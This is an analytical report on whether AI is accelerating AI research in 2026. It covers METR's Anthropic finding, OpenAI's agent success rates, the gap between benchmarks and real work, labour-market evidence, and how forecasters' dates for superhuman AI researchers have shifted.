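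The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration may have come from training reasoning models, as OpenAI's did a year earlier, rather than from AI doing research. In 2024 the leading edge of AI began to improve about twice as fast as before, and nearly all of that change came from OpenAI, which had started training reasoning models on a large scale. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI doing research, since AI agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

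METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. But its public argument that such causes can't explain a lasting speed-up is weak against nostalgebraist's argument, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. So the case for AI as the main cause today depends heavily on the redacted evidence. Future scores should help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic had a delayed gain from reasoning, its progress should stay at about the new rate, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas offsets the gain.

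### How much faster must the researchers be working?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure at about ten. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

1. Assume that AI caused essentially all of the doubling, and that training compute kept growing at its old rate.
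2. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Since compute didn't speed up, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable and uses a range of 2 to 3.
3. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Assume that the two matter equally and that only labour has sped up. Labour must then have increased by the square of the improvement, which is 4 to 9 times.
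4. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of fast progress, the researchers need even more help to keep up the same pace, so the figure today may be about 10.

The second step is easy to reproduce. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of a total rate of 1, doubling the total brings it to 2. Compute still contributes 0.5, so algorithms must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If compute used to contribute only a third, algorithms must contribute 2.5 times as much as before.

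The third step uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics. If labour and experimental computing power have equal weights, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Nine times the labour with the same computing power therefore gives three times the progress.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. The next table uses the equal split between compute and algorithms and leaves out the fourth step.

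| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by an overall figure of either 1.3 or 3, so the same reasoning supports anything from under 3 to 25. The result also depends heavily on labour's assumed share of algorithmic progress. If that share were two-thirds instead of half, the ninefold figure would fall to about five, and if it were one-third, the figure would rise to 27.

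The first assumption also conflicts slightly with METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, algorithms would contribute 0.7 without AI's help and 1.5 with it. That increase requires about 4.6 times the labour, which is near the bottom of Cotra's range. Cotra shows convincingly that researchers must speed up by well over a factor of two to double progress, but her figure of ten is a rough guess.

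### What the staff say

Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. Cotra notes that this fits well with her figure of ten.

METR treated the figure of 12 as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It came from informal polls on the company's messaging system, which people answered with little thought, and a gain for one employee needn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned, about its own survey of AI use in May, that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. They have to imagine doing the same work without AI, including much that they would otherwise never have attempted. For example, someone who uses AI to build a small tool in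 ten minutes may count it as a day's work because it would once have taken that long, even if the tool was barely worth ten minutes.

If Ord is right that overall progress has sped up by only 1.4 times, the simple calculation above gives a labour speed-up of about three, and the staff's estimate is nearly four times too high. The close match between 10 and 12 would then be a coincidence.

Code output provides a partial check. Suppose a programmer used to spend half the day coding and half on planning, meetings and reviews, and that each piece of code requires a fixed amount of this other work. Even if coding became instant, the programmer could produce only twice as much. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024, so this strict limit doesn't hold. Kwa, another METR researcher giving a personal view, has tried to infer the researchers' true speed-up from such figures,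 though some colleagues disagree with the method. This is difficult because people write different code when code is easier to produce. They may test many more ideas, most of which are less promising than the few they would once have chosen.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many pieces.

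Perplexity expresses loss more intuitively. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. The loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. A better model might have a perplexity of 3 and a loss of about 1.10.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because each further reduction normally requires a much larger increase in computing power, so progress would be expected to slow.

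The factor of seven sounds more dramatic than it should because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, so this measure did not capture most of the improvement.

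The flat period may also be partly an illusion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces. If the new pieces are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a better model can appear no better than the one before it. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The test text was a fairly small sample of the company's own code, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI made the measurement.

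Even so, the record makes a general acceleration more likely, because it comes from a second company and because predicting unseen text is harder to game than a benchmark with known questions. But it is not direct evidence of the cause. OpenAI could have found a better method without much help from AI, and nobody outside the company can tell how much its models contributed.

### What the mathematical results add

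The most striking achievements of 2026 were in mathematics. AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years, Rodriguez notes, and in September it solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

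No model could have memorised these solutions, because they didn't exist yet. The results therefore contradict the claim that AI only repeats what people have already worked out. They also show that an average of test scores can miss important progress. According to Rodriguez, METR observed that AI's scores on mathematics tests were not rising much faster than before, even while AI was solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

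But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because answers can be checked. A program called a proof checker can verify each logical step of a proof, regardless of how the proof was found. During training, a company can therefore let a model attempt a huge number of problems and reinforce whatever worked. The trained model can also make many attempts at a new problem and keep the one that passes.

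Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If a checker can identify correct proofs, the model will solve the problem almost every time. Otherwise, someone has to find the roughly five correct proofs among the 500. A company deciding whether to enter a new market also has no such checker, and it can usually make only one attempt and may not learn for years whether it chose well.

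AI research falls between these cases. A model can quickly test whether a change makes a program run faster or lowers the loss of a small model, so it can make many attempts at such problems, much as it does in mathematics. But an idea that works on a small model may fail in an expensive training run that takes months, and no automatic check can determine which question a company should study next. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress, but far less impressive than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI will soon do the checkable parts of AI research extremely well. How much that speeds up AI research overall depends on how much of it can be checked easily, and the best evidence on that is inside the companies.

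## Do gains on tests carry over into real work and the economy?

Gains on tests do carry over into real work, but much of the gain does not reach the wider economy. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them, well below what benchmark scores would suggest. Programmers write far more code with AI but release only somewhat more software, and economists can barely detect AI's effect in figures for output and jobs.

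### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how often its coding agents finish the work its researchers give them. From March to October 2026, their success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The researchers wanted these tasks done, so the results are better evidence about real work than benchmark scores are. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Two of the figures below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

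| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Much of the difference probably arises because an agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong, while code that runs a model for millions of users has to be fast and fit into a large existing system.

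The upward trend is less certain than the percentages make it look. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out the cases it couldn't settle. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose 80% of delegated tasks involve code for running models, with 25% success, and 20% involve monitoring, with 79%. The overall success rate is 36%. If the mix changes to half and half, the rate rises to 52%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. A changing mix can also hide improvement, because researchers may give harder problems to better agents.

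In one internal poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But they still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind the company's latest models. The exceptions came from staff working on pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of whom said the agent had contributed key insights.

The growing amount of work done by AI agents at OpenAI has not yet produced a comparable jump in the company's measured progress. By October, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. But on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different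 versions of the index, and an average over more than a year could hide a recent acceleration.

### Do the benchmark charts exaggerate?

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate what AI can do at work. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam puts the 80% time horizon for real work at about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The gap widened from June to October because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew slowly.

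Part of the gap exists because an hour of work means different things in the two sets of data. The people METR timed didn't know the code they were working on, as emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points out. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's time estimates assume such a specialist, that difference alone could reduce the gaps to between threefold and fourfold. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations from a different index. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was between three and four hours, only about 12 to 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though newer models would probably do better.

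The slow growth is harder to explain away, but it depends a lot on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check using METR's curve, in which the odds of success are (*H*/*t*)ᵇ. If the typical task in the two groups takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness, *b* | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
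| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, so it doubled about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved. That result relies on a risky extrapolation from two groups of long tasks down to 16 minutes, but it is consistent with Naam's finding. It suggests that the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

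Some of that unreliability may have nothing to do with the agents. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible to complete because they are too vague or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest, or odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If *b* is 1, its 80% horizon will look a quarter as long as it would if every request were possible. Naam tries to correct for this and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions.

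Real work also differs from METR's tasks in ways that make it harder for AI. Witkin quotes METR's own list of these differences. For example, METR's tasks are scored automatically, don't involve other agents, and have few penalties for mistakes. METR also identified 16 features that make a task "messy". These features lower AI's performance more than people's, but AI improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on neat ones. So Naam is right that a six-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean AI can reliably do six hours of an expert's work, but there is weaker evidence that AI is improving slowly at real work.

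### Judgement and consistency

METR has started testing AI on work that a program can't score. In its November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

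The models are improving at test design, though. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings are much cruder than a time horizon, and one METR researcher expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

A Princeton-led team that included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave agents a more realistic test in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026). The team took the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of AI use to answer them. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents had written and rejected both attempts.

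The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with hours left and had spent less than half their budget for AI use.

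Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the experiment tests the ability to tell whether an unpromising result comes from a bad idea or a bad experiment, which automated AI research would require.

AI also still makes mistakes on very simple problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently within a family.

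That fall is roughly what we would expect if mistakes were independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), and would complete a job with 50 such steps only 22% of the time. To finish that job 80% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.6% of the time. It can do better if it notices and corrects its mistakes, as people do.

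Vision errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Google's exam. Another test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), used tasks such as counting tangled loops, which require looking around an image repeatedly. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems, while three people averaged 96%. Poor vision would matter a lot for a robot or an agent that inspects engineering drawings, but much less for one that writes code. The weakness may be temporary, as *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress on Google's questions over the previous six months.

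### More code, somewhat more software

Early experiments with programmers showed that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

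AI has since improved, and the result has probably reversed. When METR repeated the experiment with some of the same programmers, they took about 18% less time with AI, though the 95% interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain may well be larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes plans to redesign the study, partly because programmers now run several agents at once, which makes it unclear how long any one task takes.

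The newer studies are much larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise.

This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of code without an obvious collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done. People who must double their pull requests can split one change into two, and a useless change may not be bad enough to reverse.

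Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so much of the additional software may have few users.

A simple model can explain the difference. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while the other 64% takes as long as before. The release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the original time, so the team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more. To increase output further, AI would have to speed up the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and persuading people to use it. Agents may soon do much of the reviewing, but they can't create demand for an unwanted product.

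### Output and jobs

The same logic applies to a whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years in four steps:

1. AI can help with about 20% of work tasks.
2. Using it will be profitable for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. It will save about 27% of the labour cost of each.
4. Labour makes up a bit over half of total costs, so the overall gain is about 0.7%.

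Acemoglu based his estimate on savings from early experiments with chatbots, so it looks too low for the agents of 2026. If AI became profitable for half of all tasks and halved their labour costs, the same calculation would give about 14%. That would be a boom by recent standards, but far short of the tenfold acceleration of growth that forecasters often use to define transformative AI. The method mostly counts cheaper ways of doing existing work, whereas enthusiasts expect most of the growth to come from new inventions.

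Studies of workers have found small effects so far. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but the researchers found essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024.

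AI may have hurt the job prospects of young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from a large payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

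These findings are compatible, because firms can stop hiring beginners without changing anyone else's pay or hours. The American result might partly reflect a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar pattern after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. Neither study covers 2026, when agents became far more capable. As of October, Todd still saw no large effect on total employment or GDP.

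### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why rapid progress in AI might change society slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish four steps: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, individual people and firms deciding to use them, and AI spreading through society as organisations and laws adapt. Even if invention is very fast, the other steps still take time.

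Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool made by the health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when a hospital checked it independently, it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. Hospitals can't discover every such problem in a laboratory, so they have to introduce AI cautiously and learn from experience. In work where mistakes can kill people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to keep adoption well behind what AI can do.

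This view could explain the lack of disruption, which Hanania finds "even more puzzling" because AI has improved so fast. Much of the most impressive progress has been in work that few people are paid to do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a historic achievement, but there are so few mathematicians that automating all their research would barely raise GDP. Most jobs also combine tasks that AI does well with others that it does badly. An accountant whose spreadsheets take no time still has to get documents from clients and take responsibility for the result.

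In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that those who see AI as a normal technology tend to look at markets, while those who expect something much bigger listen to people in the industry. Employment and output are hard to manipulate, so they are a useful check on insiders' claims. But they also change late. A society could have quite ordinary employment figures a year before AI replaced most of its office workers.

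### Is the disruption just late?

The standard reply to Hanania is that important technologies have always taken a long time to affect productivity. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but by 1900 electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade.

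Many factories at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts to drive every machine, which brought only modest savings. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so that owners could arrange machines to suit the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners were slow to do this because it meant replacing factories that were still usable.

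Computers had a similar delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s.

Because of these lags, the lack of growth so far is weak evidence against AI's eventual importance. But the lags don't support predictions of radical change within a few years. If AI spreads the way electricity did, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that adoption is slow, and Hanania could be wrong about AI's importance.

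AI may spread much faster than electricity because it needs fewer changes to the places that use it. An agent that could use ordinary office software as well as a new employee could start work without anyone rebuilding the office. OpenAI says its products already have more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. AI companies' revenue has also grown unusually fast, and Williams calls AI "perhaps the fastest-growing industry in human history".

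Still, many people can use a technology without using it for much. A company that lets staff ask a chatbot for advice has adopted AI, but it has changed far less than one that lets AI agents approve payments. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for how long AI can work alone won't by itself persuade firms to hand over control. Firms are likely to want evidence that AI won't make expensive mistakes when unsupervised, and the consistency results suggest their caution is reasonable.

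The most important reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for any of this. An AI company can use a new agent as soon as it works, without retraining an industry or getting a regulator's approval. If that agent helps build a better one, AI could become far more capable before most offices have adopted even the earlier version. On this view, employment figures are weak evidence of how close superintelligence is. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed supports this view, because AI had barely affected national output at the time.

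But automated research has its own obstacles. Naam estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On his estimate, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of only 1–2%, then to smaller and smaller ones, for a total of about 11–12.5%. Progress would sustain itself only if each 10% produced at least another 10%. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same, and companies keep secret much of the data needed for a better estimate. The feedback would also get stronger if agents got better at judging which research directions to pursue and when to change course, which they did badly in the Princeton experiment.

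Even if the feedback became that strong, it would first produce better software. A promising drug that an AI designed in an afternoon would still need years of clinical trials to show that it was safe, unless the AI could predict the results so well that regulators agreed to shorten the trials.

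## What dates do forecasters give now, and why do they differ?

In November 2026, forecasters who follow AI closely gave dates from 2027 to about 2040 for AI that outperforms human experts or automates all work. In the last large survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question was as late as 2116. The dates differ because people disagree about the evidence, because they are forecasting different things, and because the survey is three years old.

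METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed prompted most of the recent changes in forecasts. Lifland and colleagues changed theirs within a week. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dropped his earlier guess that superintelligence was most of a decade away. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was much less convinced in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

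| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
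| Zvi Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 33% within a year, without a slowdown |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
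| Metaculus forecasters | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own tests | Around 2030 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, median 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 10% by 2037, median 2116 |

Most of the November forecasts rely on the same METR report, so they are less independent than they look. The forecasters also belong to a small community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and that even in this community most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new dates move in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic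 and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that Anthropic is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, which is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. They then extended several trends until each reached the level of a superhuman AI researcher.

| What they extended | Arrival |
|---|---|
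| AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas are worth trying | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up that comes with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that AI can keep improving through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |

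The dates are close together, but nearly all the inputs come from one company, and two of the methods use its employees' estimates of their own productivity. If those estimates are too high, the dates from both methods are too early. But most of the extrapolations leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research, and that omission would make their dates too late.

The group's main model does include that feedback. It simulates many possible futures under different assumptions about, for example, how much research depends on computing power. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later because such futures tend to have slower growth.

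Hardly any of the simulated futures looked like this. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was under 4%. The forecasters admit this, and they could not firmly conclude what was wrong with their model.

When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, it may be chance, but the model may also be wrong. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in a model that gave the observation a 4% chance, while the alternatives, such as a different model or a faulty measurement, gave it a 20% chance. Their confidence in the model should then fall to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.04), or about 44%. These numbers are invented, but someone in that position shouldn't put much weight on the February date. The forecasters don't seem to either, since they say only that the milestone will likely come at some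 point in 2027.

The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, it would multiply progress by about 1.2. That is what the forecasters assumed for May, so AI's contribution would not have grown in six months.

A simpler formula that Lifland and colleagues published in August makes it easier to see where such dates come from. It forecasts an "automated coder", AI so good that a company would sooner fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, an automated coder needs an uplift of *U*, and the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every *d* months, the wait is:

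months = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

Other inputs are easy to defend. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, and the group estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months from staff surveys. With those numbers, the formula gives May 2027 for the automated coder. Someone who prefers METR's experiment with programmers might start from an uplift of 1.2 and, with a doubling time of ten months, would get February 2032 from the same formula, nearly five years later.

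### Earlier, later, earlier again

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their dates several times. While they were writing "AI 2027", Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. The dates then moved earlier throughout 2026.

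| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November both said that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would likely arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later, which is a good sign. If a forecaster's dates always moved earlier, anyone could predict the next revision, and the forecaster should have made it already. The group also explains its changes. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists new METR measurements and a faster estimated doubling time for time horizons as the main reasons for that update's changes.

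But some of the changes were based on impressions. In the same update, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The December 2025 model's forecast also depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. A user who set the doublings to a steady pace got a forecast of 2042 for the automated coder.

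The December 2025 revision is the most awkward. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the dates moved later in significant part because the group had come to expect less acceleration before full automation. Eleven months later, METR reported such an acceleration. Earlier in 2026, the blog Second Thoughts had noted that, by the group's own estimate, AI's uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. By November, AI's effect on the pace of progress was supposedly five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have caught up that fast, but it seems at least as likely that one of the two estimates was badly off.

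A critic called titotal advised readers to prefer plans that would survive extreme uncertainty over plans built on the AI Futures Project's model. The group replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked people to trust the model completely, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That's fair, and the group is unusually honest about its mistakes. Still, Lifland's median forecast moved by about three years in under three months, mostly because of one report whose best evidence is secret. It could easily move back if the next report is less striking.

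### What the question asks

The survey's two medians are 69 years apart, which shows how much forecasts depend on wording. The earlier date was for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The later date was for "full automation of labor", when the same is true of every occupation.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. That can't be the whole explanation, because respondents in both cases were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Perhaps people imagine something short and tidy when asked about "tasks", but a surgeon or a head teacher when asked about "occupations". Either way, researchers don't seem to have one settled date in mind.

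The form of the question matters too. The survey asked some people for the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and others for the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues say such differences can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, which are 13 and 48 years later than the medians in this survey. This survey took place before companies had released any reasoning models, and it would be surprising if the same researchers gave 2047 today.

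A survey for the main American AI society, published in 2025, is also out of date. About three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People still quote this as the verdict of the field, but "current approaches" meant the methods of 2024. Companies have changed their training a good deal since then, so the result can't settle whether the methods of 2026 will produce AGI.

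Conditions hidden in a forecast can matter as much as definitions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. On that assumption, someone might give a 55% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. If they also think there is a 25% chance that governments or companies will slow things down enough to prevent it, their overall probability should be only about 41%.

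### Erdil's case for later dates

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, AI companies have a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, but better AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, which produces still better AI. If improvements don't run out too soon, a company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this at about 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

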